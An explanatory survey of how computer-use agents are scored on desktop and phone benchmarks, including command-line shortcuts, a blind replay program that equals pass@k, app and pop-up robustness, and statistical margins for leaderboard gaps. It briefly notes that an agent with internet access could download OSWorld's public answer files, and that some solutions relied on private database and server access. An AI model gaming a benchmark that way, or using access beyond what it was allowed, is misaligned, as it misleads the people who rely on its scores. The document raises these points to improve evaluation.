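Some tasks require a terminal, such as one in which LibreOffice Writer has frozen and the user wants it closed from the command line. Others let the agent choose. To install a VS Code extension, it can click through the menus or run `code --install-extension` followed by the file's name. In another task, the user wants every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet filled with the value above it. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest.

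Agents sometimes work on GUI tasks by running code instead of using the interface. Epoch AI found that models with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents limited to the interface. It also saw models without such tools download Python packages for editing spreadsheets, though it did not count how often this happened. Some newer agents learn to combine code with interface actions. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), command-line actions make up 40.7% of the agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0.

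Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *WeaveBench* that their command-line agent solved most OSWorld tasks without screenshots. It was about as accurate as an agent that used the same model with screenshots, and it took about half as many steps.

### Phone tasks without the screen

People don't normally use a terminal on a phone, but a computer can send commands to an Android phone through adb, the developer tool that AndroidWorld's checkers use. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave adb to ordinary coding agents. The agents saw only text and had no training on phones, although their prompt included general advice drawn from Android's public documentation.

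One task is to delete a video called `backup_funny_zebra.mp4` from the Movies folder. An agent using the screen passed in seven steps by opening the Files app, finding the folder, searching for the video and confirming the deletion. The command-line agent passed in three steps by listing the folder, deleting the file and listing the folder again.

Gu and colleagues ran all of AndroidWorld and the 117 MobileWorld tasks that need neither a simulated user nor outside tools. The table compares their best command-line agent with the three screen-based agents that they ran themselves:

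| Agent | Interface | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld (117 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Command line | 71.8% | 51.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screen | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| MAI-UI-8B | Screen | 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screen | 57.8% | 13.3% |

Opus 4.7 is a much stronger model than the other three, so the table doesn't show that the command line is the better interface. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the best screen-based systems still score higher on the full benchmarks. More importantly, they worked with a language model to write command-line solutions that passed the checkers on 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 101 of the 117 from MobileWorld. Most of the remaining tasks, such as copying expenses from a photographed receipt or taking a photo, involve pictures or recordings.

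Some of these solutions may depend on access that a real assistant would not have. The agents had a tool for querying other apps' databases, which Android normally keeps private. On MobileWorld, they could also query the messaging server's database and run commands on the server, which a Slack user can't do on Slack's servers.

### Legitimate computer use or a blurred score

There is a good case for accepting these methods, because using a terminal is part of using a computer. Epoch AI considers such tasks appropriate in a benchmark of general computer use. Gu and colleagues argue that screen-based benchmarks leave out requests that suit the command line, such as deleting every file of one type or listing the apps that can see the phone's location. On 45 such tasks that they wrote, three command-line agents scored between 60.7% and 68.9%, while three screen-based agents scored between 22.2%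 and 33.3%. They chose these tasks to favour the command line, so the gap is weak evidence of how the agents would compare on phone tasks in general.

The drawback of allowing scripts is that agents with very different abilities can get the same score. Suppose one agent uses scripts to complete all of the 45% of OSWorld tasks that allow them, then completes half of the others through the interface. It scores 72.5%. Another agent works only through the interface and completes 72.5% of both groups. It gets the same score but is far better with software that has no command line. Likewise, a new model may score higher because it is better at scripting, not because it uses the interface better.

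Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. OSWorld's score is reasonable evidence that an agent can complete tasks on a Linux computer with whatever tools it has. It is weaker evidence of skill with a graphical interface, because measuring that skill requires some control over the agent's methods.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that control in *GUI vs. CLI*. They adapted 440 desktop tasks, mostly from OpenComputer, and rewrote the instructions to describe only the result. One group of agents could use only the mouse, keyboard and screenshots, while the other could use only a fixed set of commands for each application and could not edit the output files directly. Both groups had the same starting states and checkers.

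GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the interface but only 24.3% through the commands. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 55.9% and 24.3%. The best command-line agent, which used GPT-5.5, reached 48.2%. Much of the difference came from gaps in the commands, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the checkers tested. After Zhou and colleagues filled the gaps, command-line success rose to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper limit because they used the checkers' requirements to decide what to add.

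These results show that success depends on the tools as well as the model, and that using a script is not always easier. Wei and colleagues also found higher pass rates for screen-based agents on a shared set of tasks, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 141 seconds per task with a command line and 622 seconds without one. A weakness of Zhou and colleagues' comparison is that it depends on the agents following restrictions given in their prompts.

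Another solution is to choose tasks that need both the command line and the screen. In one WeaveBench task, the agent plays a desktop game to find a fault and then repairs the game's code. The best combination of model and harness passed 41.2% of the 114 tasks. In a separate test, no agent passed more than 3.5% with only the command line or more than 1.8% with only the screen. The screen-only score was low partly because screenshots filled the model's memory before the task ended.

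Qwen-UI-Agent's heavier use of commands on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that longer tasks aren't necessarily a better test of how well an agent uses the interface. *Learn from Move* (2026) questions longer workflows for this reason and instead tests whether an agent can learn how unfamiliar controls behave by using them.

### A script that never looks at the screen

An agent that writes a script still has to work out what the task requires, but D'Oro and colleagues built a program that doesn't. For each task, they recorded the clicks, taps and keystrokes from a successful attempt by a leading model. Their program, about one megabyte in size, then repeated those actions in order without looking at the screen.

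They ran it on OSWorld, on MobileWorld and on DigiWorld, a phone benchmark of their own in which the starting conditions vary:

| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the recordings | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Replay program | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The recordings came from Gemini 3 Pro for MobileWorld and Claude Opus 4.6 for the other two. The MobileWorld figures cover only 96 of its 201 tasks, because D'Oro and colleagues could not run the others reliably.

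Replaying recorded actions works on OSWorld and MobileWorld because every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so the "Save" button will be where it was last time. Small timing differences or a changed website can still make a replay fail. AndroidWorld's parameterised tasks give some protection because details such as a contact's name change between attempts, and a recording would type the previous name.

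The program can beat the model it copies because the model has to succeed again on every attempt, while the program needs only one success to copy.

### Why replay scores equal pass@k

This advantage can be calculated exactly. Suppose the model has probability p of completing a certain task, and the researchers let it try k times. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

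1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If at least one of the model's k attempts succeeds, the program has a recording to replay. The replay will also succeed if the machine always starts in the same state and always responds to the same actions in the same way. If every attempt fails, the program has no recording and fails the task. Under these conditions, its chance of success is therefore the chance that the model succeeds at least once in k attempts.

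That chance, averaged over all the tasks, is by definition pass@k, which some papers report for agents. The program's expected score therefore equals the model's pass@k.

For example, take a benchmark with three tasks on which a model's chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and let it try each task five times:

| Chance on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in five | Chance of five successes in five |
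|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 41.0% | 0.001% |
| **Average: 50%** | **79.3%** | **20.7%** |

The model's expected score is 50%, but a program that replays the model's successes would have an expected score of about 79%. With 50 attempts per task, that would rise to 99.8%. As long as the model has some chance of success on each task, the program's expected score approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

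Researchers first used pass@k for models that write code. A developer can generate five programs, test them separately and keep one that works, and the failures do no harm. An agent's failed attempts, however, may change the machine. If the agent sends a message to the wrong person, a later success doesn't undo the mistake. D'Oro and colleagues therefore argue that the success rate on a single attempt is the relevant figure for users.

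The last column of the table shows how consistently an agent succeeds, which pass@k leaves out. The model that scores 79% when one success in five attempts is enough would score only 21% if all five had to succeed. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same OSWorld tasks to find out why an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. They found that reliability depends on both how clearly the instruction specifies the task and how much the agent's behaviour varies between attempts.

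### What the replay experiment does not show

D'Oro and colleagues gave the program recordings of successful attempts at the very tasks it would face. To pass OSWorld by memory, an ordinary model would need to have seen similar recordings during training and to reproduce them closely enough. The experiment provides no evidence that this has happened.

The DigiWorld results are some evidence that leading models don't rely only on memorised sequences. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 45.7% of the tasks, compared with 6.9% for blind repetition. It scored higher on OSWorld, but the difference doesn't measure how much memorisation helped there, because the two benchmarks have different tasks on different kinds of device.

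The experiment does show that a high score on a benchmark with fixed starting states can't rule out memorization, because a model that had memorized the right clicks could score as well as one that understood the screen. D'Oro and colleagues still think the tasks test real abilities, but they want the starting conditions to vary. OSWorld's correct answers are also public, so an agent with internet access could in principle download the finished file, although Epoch AI knew of no case where this had happened.

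### DigiWorld and its five principles

To prevent this kind of success, D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for a benchmark, which they call PRISM:

- **Privileged verification:** the checker reads the system's internal state wherever possible.
- **Realistic environments:** the apps look and behave like real ones.
- **Integrity-checked configurations:** software confirms that each version of a task is possible, consistent and not already complete.
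- **Sandboxed execution:** the benchmark needs nothing from outside and can return to any chosen starting state.
- **Multifactorial variability:** several features of the environment vary independently.

DigiWorld has 15 purpose-built Android apps, including email, banking, shopping and flight booking. Its 387 task templates have more than 4,300 versions with different details, such as sending $50 to Alice or $200 to Bob. Each app also has about ten sets of user data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. Combined with the task versions, these give more than 3.2 million verified combinations. A recording of the right taps for Alice will probably miss if she is further down a longer contact list. A program that replays recorded taps succeeded mainly on simple requests such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

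These changes have much less effect on agents that look at the screen. In pairs of tests that differed only in visual theme, Claude's success rate shifted by 16 percentage points on average. But when an agent attempts each version only a few times, much of a shift like this is due to chance. D'Oro and colleagues estimate that the real differences between versions of a task have a standard deviation of only about 5 points.

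D'Oro and colleagues judge that none of the ten earlier benchmarks they reviewed meets all five principles. They rate OSWorld and MobileWorld as failing on variability, and AndroidWorld as meeting that principle only in part, because it changes the details of a task but not the app's appearance. Some of these ratings are open to question. They rate OSWorld as fully sandboxed, although some of its tasks depend on live websites. They also give DigiWorld full marks for realism because its apps imitate commercial ones, although it doesn't test agents on the commercial apps themselves.

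### The same goal in a different app

DigiWorld changes what is in an app and how it looks, but the agent still uses the same 15 apps. People use many different apps for the same purpose. Tran and colleagues built AnyAppBench from 11 of AndroidWorld's apps and 41 others with similar functions. In one task, an agent has to set an alarm for 6:00 PM in several clock apps, and succeeds if the alarm exists and is switched on. The team included a task in an app only after confirming that a person could complete it there with the taps, swipes and typing available to the agents.

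Eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone completed 38.7% of the tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Two others used one model to plan and another to find the right place to tap. The table includes all 13, and separates the 48 tasks based on AndroidWorld from the 52 that Tran and colleagues wrote:

| Agent | AndroidWorld tasks, original apps | AndroidWorld tasks, new apps | New tasks, original apps | New tasks, new apps |
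|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| Average of 13 agents | 46.0% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 31.4% |

In the original apps, the agents did about as well on average on the new tasks as on AndroidWorld's. Changing the app lowered their average scores by 13 to 14 points on both sets of tasks. Familiarity with AndroidWorld's particular tasks therefore doesn't explain the average drop. It might still matter for individual agents such as UI Voyager-4B, which scored 31 points lower on the new tasks than on AndroidWorld's, even in the original apps. Tran and colleagues mention that some agents were tuned on AndroidWorld's tasks, but don't say which.

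The drop may have occurred because the agents know the original apps from training, or because the new apps are harder to use. Tran and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, because the developers of most agents don't disclose what they trained on. The results vary greatly from app to app. On the two contact tasks from AndroidWorld, the agents averaged 84.6% in Google Contacts but 9.0% in an app called Connect You. On the new map tasks, they did slightly better in the two new apps than in the original. Whatever caused the drop, success in one calendar app is weak evidence that an agent can manage another.

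Tran and colleagues also tested whether the agents lacked a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short list of steps for each task without seeing the app, and five agents received the list with their instructions. Their success rate rose by 3.2 points in five categories of app and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. In the categories where it rose, the agents gained more in the original apps than in the new ones. A plan doesn't help much if the agent can't find the controls needed to carry it out, such as the button that saves a contact.

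### Pop-ups, rotated screens and lost taps

Benchmarks also usually keep the device calm while the agent works. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, added disturbances to AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and left the instructions and checkers unchanged. They used 24 disturbances in three groups:

- **Changes to what the agent sees**, such as larger text, a dark theme or a screen turned on its side.
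- **Changes to what its actions do**, such as a tap that has no effect or an app that freezes.
- **Unexpected screens**, such as advertisements, notifications and security warnings.

Each task had one disturbance, which was the same for every agent. Liu and colleagues allowed 20 times as many steps as a person needs, so an agent had plenty of time to close an advertisement and carry on. These are the results for the six agents that they ran both with and without disturbances:

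| Agent | Ordinary AndroidWorld | With disturbances | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 |

The paper reports that disturbances lowered eight agents' scores by 13 to 36 points overall. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the largest drop, but its score without disturbances comes from its developers' paper, so a difference in set-up may explain some of the gap. The other UI-TARS agent lost only 3 to 13 points, depending on the kind of disturbance, which doesn't fit the stated range.

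The agents' ranking also changes. GUI-Owl-7B ranked third under ordinary conditions and first with disturbances, ahead of two agents more than four times its size. Each agent attempted each task only once in each condition, so GUI-Owl-7B's lead of about six tasks may partly be luck.

Liu and colleagues read the failed attempts and found four common patterns. Some agents kept tapping where a button would normally be after the layout had changed. Others continued as if a failed tap had worked. Some treated a pop-up as part of the task. For example, GUI-Owl-32B had successfully recorded and saved an audio clip without disturbances, but when a security warning appeared during the same task, it opened the phone's security settings and never returned to the recording. In the fourth pattern, an agent closed the pop-up correctly but then lost track of the task.

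Lost and delayed taps generally hurt performance less, because agents tend to try again when the screen doesn't change. The results for individual disturbances are less certain. Message notifications reduced the average success of six agents from 73% to 13%, but every agent's score was a multiple of 20%, which suggests that only five tasks included this disturbance.

The same weaknesses also seem to contribute to failures without disturbances. Liu and colleagues added a step in which GUI-Owl-7B checked whether it was stuck, distracted or off course. This reduced its failures from 60 tasks to 50 with disturbances, and from 44 to 35 without them. *AgentHijack* (2026) applies similar disturbances to desktop agents on OSWorld tasks. These include pop-ups, changes in screen resolution, minimised windows and network errors.

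### A computer that someone already uses

Even a benchmark with pop-ups starts from a machine its makers have prepared. *OpenGCUA* (2026), which describes an open system for computer use, lists ways a real user's computer differs. It has files, open tabs and logged-in accounts from earlier work, and the window the agent needs may be behind another one. The user may also keep working while the agent runs, so the agent can't assume that it alone controls the mouse, keyboard or active window.

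Personal data can also change an app's screens permanently. A music app used for years has different playlists and suggestions from a newly installed copy, and the same request may take different steps. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) notes that robustness studies have mostly tested artificial or temporary changes, such as AndroidReality's pop-ups. An agent could handle all of these and still work better on one person's phone than on another's.

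## How precise and comparable a success rate is

An agent that completes 99 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks scores 85.3%. On a second run of the same tasks, it might complete 97 or 101, because models don't always give the same answer and apps don't always load at the same speed. Its score could change more on 116 new tasks of the same kind, because those tasks might happen to be easier or harder.

In an extreme case, an agent always completes the same 50 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and always fails the rest. It would score 50% on every rerun, but its score on fresh sets of 100 similar tasks would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, because some sets would contain more of the tasks it can do. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each task would have the same standard deviation even on reruns of the same set.

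If pᵢ is an agent's chance of completing task i, p̄ is its average chance and N is the number of tasks, then

variance on reruns = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

variance on new tasks = p̄(1 − p̄) / N

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. On average, variance is larger on new tasks, and the gap grows as tasks differ more in difficulty.

A few agents on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard have several runs, so the variation between runs can be compared with the variation expected from new tasks. In Yutori's copy of the results, Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula gives 2.5 points for new tasks. Variance is the square of these figures, so differences between runs account for only about a third of the total variance. The rest depends on which tasks the benchmark contains, and more reruns would not reduce it.

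Most agents on the leaderboard have only one run, so their listed standard deviation of 0.0 doesn't measure how much their scores vary.

### AndroidWorld's seed experiment

A new random seed in AndroidWorld keeps the same 116 task templates, so it changes the test more than a rerun but less than a new set of tasks would. In 2024, Rawles and colleagues ran their GPT-4 Turbo agent with three seeds. It scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, an average of 29.0%.

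The highest and lowest scores of this agent, which read the accessibility tree, were 6.9 points apart. A version that also received labelled screenshots scored 5.2 points lower. Because that gap is smaller than 6.9 points and the comparison used one seed, it is weak evidence that the screenshots did any harm.

To find out why scores varied, Rawles and colleagues ran each of five tasks 20 times with the same details and 20 times with different ones. Results varied even when the details stayed the same, but varied more when the details changed. For example, the agent never managed to add an expense with the fixed details but sometimes did with different ones.

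The expense category explained much of the difference between seeds. "Housing" and "Social" were visible when the form opened, but the agent had to scroll sideways to reach "Food", which it never managed to do. A developer who used only one seed could conclude either that the agent couldn't add expenses at all or that it could add them reliably. Rawles and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over seeds.

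These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Current agents complete nearly every task, so their scores have less room to vary and the 6.9-point range doesn't apply to them.

### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true success rate. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

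D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for results that are either pass or fail. For a success rate p̂ on n attempts,

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% coverage. For 99 successes in 116 attempts, p̂ is 0.853, the centre is 84.2% and the half-width is 6.4 points. The interval therefore runs from 77.8% to 90.6%, or about 78% to 91%.

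The simpler Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives almost the same range here, 79% to 92%. The two intervals differ much more when there are few attempts. If an agent passes a task three times out of three, the Wald interval has zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%.

D'Oro and colleagues simulated this problem using success rates based on their DigiWorld results. With three attempts at each version of a task, the Wald interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval stayed close to 95%.

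### Tasks that share an app

The calculation for 99 out of 116 assumes that the tasks are independent, but many of them use the same apps. Simple Calendar Pro appears in 17 AndroidWorld tasks, the Settings app in 15 and the note-taking app Markor in 14. An agent that can't use the calendar's date picker may fail several tasks for that one reason.

Under a standard approximation, the variance of the success rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent tasks, where m is the number of tasks per app and ρ is the correlation between results within an app. With six tasks per app and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the variance doubles. The 116 tasks would then provide as much information as 58 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 74% to 92%.

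D'Oro and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty by resampling their results, a technique called the bootstrap. Their version follows the structure of the benchmark:

1. Within each app, draw task templates at random until there are as many as before. The same template can be drawn more than once.
2. For each template, draw from the versions tested, which differ in details such as the data and the visual theme.
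3. For each version, draw from the agent's attempts.
4. Average the results within each app, then average the apps.

They repeat this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. To test the method, they simulated a benchmark with 15 apps, so that they knew the true score:

| What the method resamples | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and versions | 56% |
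| Attempts, versions and templates | 95% |

Resampling the templates matters because some are much harder than others. In the DigiWorld results, success rates within an app had a standard deviation of about 25 points between templates, but only about 5 points between versions of one template. Writing new tasks therefore usually measures an agent's overall ability more precisely than repeating the old ones.

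In another simulation, where templates differed less in difficulty, the full method's intervals contained the true score every time, so they were wider than necessary.

The method treats the apps as fixed because they were chosen deliberately, so its interval applies to new tasks in the same apps, not to new apps. In AnyAppBench, changing the app lowered average scores by 13 to 14 points, a drop that no interval calculated from AndroidWorld alone would account for.

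Averaging by app also changes the score. On AndroidWorld, the single task in Simple Draw Pro would count as much as all the calendar tasks together. This suits a reader who cares equally about every app, but the result can't be compared with ordinary AndroidWorld scores.

### Step limits, harnesses and extra attempts

Confidence intervals don't cover differences in how developers ran the test. The step limit is one of the largest. These OSWorld-Verified scores come from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard:

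| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points when the limit rose from 15 steps to 100. Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with 100 steps than with 50, but each score comes from one run, so the drop could easily be chance.

Raising the step limit can also change which agent scores higher. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores at different limits, including some for Yutori's own model, Navigator n2. GPT-5.5 led Navigator n2 by 46.7% to 45.5% at 150 steps, but Navigator n2 led by 62.0% to 49.5% at 300 steps.

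The harness also affects the score. Four harnesses on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard used Claude Opus 4.5 with a 100-step limit and scored 66.0%, 67.1%, 74.5% and 76.3%. Code tools don't fully explain the spread, because the lowest-scoring harness had them and the one at 67.1% didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% in a harness with code tools.

The scores of early phone agents also depended on how the agent was designed, not only on the model it used. With GPT-4 Turbo, Rawles and colleagues' full agent completed 30.6% of AndroidWorld, while a simpler version, without the detailed guidelines or the step in which the agent reviewed its last action, completed 19.8%. Giving the agent labelled screenshots as well as the accessibility tree lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 5.2 points but raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 3.4.

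Some systems make several attempts at each task and submit the one that looks best. With GPT-5, Agent S3 scored 62.6% with one attempt and 69.9% when it could choose from ten. The higher score is a legitimate result for the whole system, but it isn't comparable with a single-attempt score. Pass@k, which counts a task as completed if any of k attempts succeeds, isn't comparable with a single-attempt score either. The agent Surfer 2 completed 87.1% of AndroidWorld tasks with one attempt per task, and 93.1% by pass@3.

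Developers can also raise a score by choosing the best of several settings. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement are the highest at any level of reasoning effort. If four levels were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the four would be about 2 points too high on average. Developers could avoid this by choosing the level on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

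A slow or unreliable machine can lower a score too. For example, an agent may receive a screenshot before an app has finished loading, tap a button that isn't there yet and waste a step. Technical problems can also change which tasks a team can run. D'Oro and colleagues ran only part of MobileWorld because they lacked access to some outside tools, the Mastodon and Mattermost servers were unstable on their machines, and eight shopping tasks failed for every model.

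### Different versions under one name

A benchmark can keep its name while its tasks change. Epoch AI found that OSWorld's makers had changed the instructions for about 10% of its tasks, or roughly 36, since the July 2025 repair. If those changes let an agent pass half of these tasks after failing them before, its score would rise by about 5 percentage points even if the agent had not improved.

Leaving out the eight Google Drive tasks has a smaller effect, and Xie and colleagues ask developers to say whether they left them out. An agent that completed 307 of the other 361 tasks would score 85.0%. On all 369, it would score between 83.2% and 85.4%, depending on how many of the eight it completed.

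The latest OSWorld 2.0 scores are less comparable. Anthropic reported a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, while OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. OpenAI used the official grading and only the tasks that work without internet access.

Claude Opus 5 has a score in both tests, so the other two models can be compared through it. It scored 70.2% in OpenAI's comparison and, according to a summary by Tabbit, 75.4% in Anthropic's. Fable 5.1 beat it by 2.5 points in Anthropic's test, and GPT-6 Astra beat it by 2.4 points in OpenAI's. If the modifications helped every model equally, Fable 5.1's apparent lead of 5.3 points over GPT-6 Astra would shrink to 0.1 points. They may not have helped every model equally, but the raw scores are a poor guide to which model is better.

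OSWorld 2.0 scores come in two forms that a reader could confuse. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Yutori lists partial scores, which are much higher. Epoch AI also records each run's step limit, tools and reasoning setting, which makes it easier to find comparable results.

### What "above human" means

Xie and colleagues report that people completed 267 of the 369 original OSWorld tasks, or 72.36%. The participants were computer science students with basic software skills who hadn't seen the tasks or used the programs before.

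In March 2026, Future Humanism (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model to score above human level, with 75% on OSWorld-Verified. Its lead of 2.6 points is too small to support that claim, because the Wilson interval for the human score alone runs from about 68% to 77%. The students who set the human score also worked on the original OSWorld tasks, and the repairs made for OSWorld-Verified may have removed faults that lowered their score.

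More recent agents have scored well above 80%, so chance is no longer a good explanation for their lead. These scores suggest that agents complete more of the tasks than beginners do, such as a student opening GIMP for the first time, but they don't show that agents edit pictures better than someone who uses GIMP every day.

It is also unclear why the students failed, though Epoch AI suspects a mixture of ambiguous instructions, faulty tasks and low motivation. If a checker rejected a correct result or a student lost interest, the failure is weak evidence of how well people use computers.

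AndroidWorld's human score of 80.0% comes from two software engineers, who had one attempt at each task. Some of their errors were misreadings or small slips, and Rawles and colleagues attribute others to not knowing the app. A Wilson interval would account for the limited number of tasks, but not for the possibility that two other people would have been more careful or known the apps better.

An agent's developers can study failed attempts, improve the harness and run the benchmark again. People would probably also score higher if they could practise on the same apps and check their work. Their scores would then be a fairer comparison for judging whether an agent could replace someone who does the job regularly.

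Even if an agent's average score were higher than people's in a fair comparison, that wouldn't mean it can do everything people can. An agent that scores 86% on OSWorld-Verified still fails about 50 tasks, and people might find some of those easy. The success rate also doesn't measure speed. Rawles and colleagues' agent took about three times as long as people on AndroidWorld. For OSWorld 2.0, annotators estimated how long people would need, but those estimates can't show whether an agent scores higher than people would.

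### The latest scores

The table gives recent scores on the four benchmarks, with the newest scores from early September 2026. It doesn't cover models released later that autumn.

Most of the OSWorld-Verified scores come from the official results. Xie and colleagues verify a result by running the agent themselves or, if they trust the institution, by accepting its records of the attempts. One other score, from R&D World (2026), is Anthropic's own figure for Claude Fable 5. Agentpedia describes that figure as an average over five runs.

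| Benchmark | Agent | Score | Date | Set-up | Who ran or verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | July 2026 | Harness with code tools, 100 steps, one run | OSWorld's makers |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | August 2026 | Model without code tools, 100 steps, one run | OSWorld's makers |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | June 2026 | Average of five runs | Anthropic |
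| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | August 2026 | Model without code tools, 100 steps, one run | OSWorld's makers |
| AndroidWorld | System in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* | 100% | 2026 | Several cooperating agents | Its developers |
| AndroidWorld | AGI-0 | 97.4% | October 2025 | Agent using screenshots | Its developers |
| AndroidWorld | MAI-UI-235B | 76.7% | January 2026 | Single model using screenshots | Its developers |
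| MobileWorld | Agent built on GPT-5 | 51.7% | December 2025 | All 201 tasks | MobileWorld's makers |
| MobileWorld | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 51.9% | 2026 | Command line, 117 tasks | Gu and colleagues |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | May 2026 | Screen only, 96 tasks | D'Oro and colleagues |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | September 2026 | Modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |
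| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | September 2026 | Offline tasks, official grading | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | September 2026 | Offline tasks, official grading | OSWorld 2.0's makers |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | September 2026 | Offline tasks, official grading | OpenAI |

### Which differences are large enough to interpret

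If two agents with success rates a and b each attempt n tasks, a rough 95% margin for the difference between them is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n)

On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points, but the margin of error is 5.2 points. Two runs of the same agent could also differ by 2.6 points. If the standard deviation between runs were 1.5 points, as it is for Agent S3, about 95% of pairs of runs would differ by at most roughly 4 points. Fable 5's two scores differ by one point, well within that range.

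The margin is usually too wide, however, because it is calculated as if the agents had attempted separate sets of tasks. Since they attempted the same ones, a better test uses only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. Fable 5 completed about nine more tasks than Opus 5. If their results differed only on those nine, chance would produce such a one-sided split 0.4% of the time. But if Fable 5 alone passed 29 tasks and Opus 5 alone passed 20, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Xie and colleagues publish the trajectories behind the verified results, so other researchers can make this comparison.

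Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads Fable 5 by 4.2 points, just within the 4.7-point margin of error. Even if the lead is real, it could come from the harness and its code tools instead of a better model. By contrast, Fable 5 scored 86.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October 2025 with the same step limit and also without code tools. That 23-point gap is far too large to be chance, and edits to a tenth of the instructions couldn't explain all of it.

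The top two scores on AndroidWorld are three tasks apart. The Wilson interval for the perfect score, 116 out of 116, is 96.8% to 100%, so AGI-0's 97.4% is compatible with the same true success rate. The benchmark can no longer distinguish between agents at this level. The 23-point gap between the perfect score and MAI-UI-235B's is much too large to be due to chance, but the perfect score came from a team of agents, and MAI-UI-235B is a single model.

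The MobileWorld scores cover different sets of tasks, so their order shows very little about which agent is better. Claude Code's 51.9% is close to the GPT-5 agent's 51.7%, but Claude Code attempted only 117 of the 201 tasks. The only score that covers the full benchmark is the oldest, so it probably understates what current agents can do.

For OSWorld 2.0, the margin of error depends on how much an agent's partial scores vary from task to task, which can't be determined from the averages. It would be widest if every task scored either 0 or 1. The margin of error on the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would then be about 12 points with all 108 tasks, compared with a lead of 6.9 points for GPT-6 Astra. The true margin is probably smaller, because agents earn partial credit on many tasks and both models attempted the same ones. GPT-6 Astra may well be better, but confirming it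 would require the scores for individual tasks. Its lead over Opus 5 is only 2.4 points, which is weaker evidence that it is the better model.

The improvement since June is easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest partial score when OSWorld 2.0 appeared, at 54.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 17.8 points higher in September. That gain exceeds the largest possible margin of error for 108 tasks, about 13 points. However, some of it could come from GPT-6 Astra attempting only the offline tasks.
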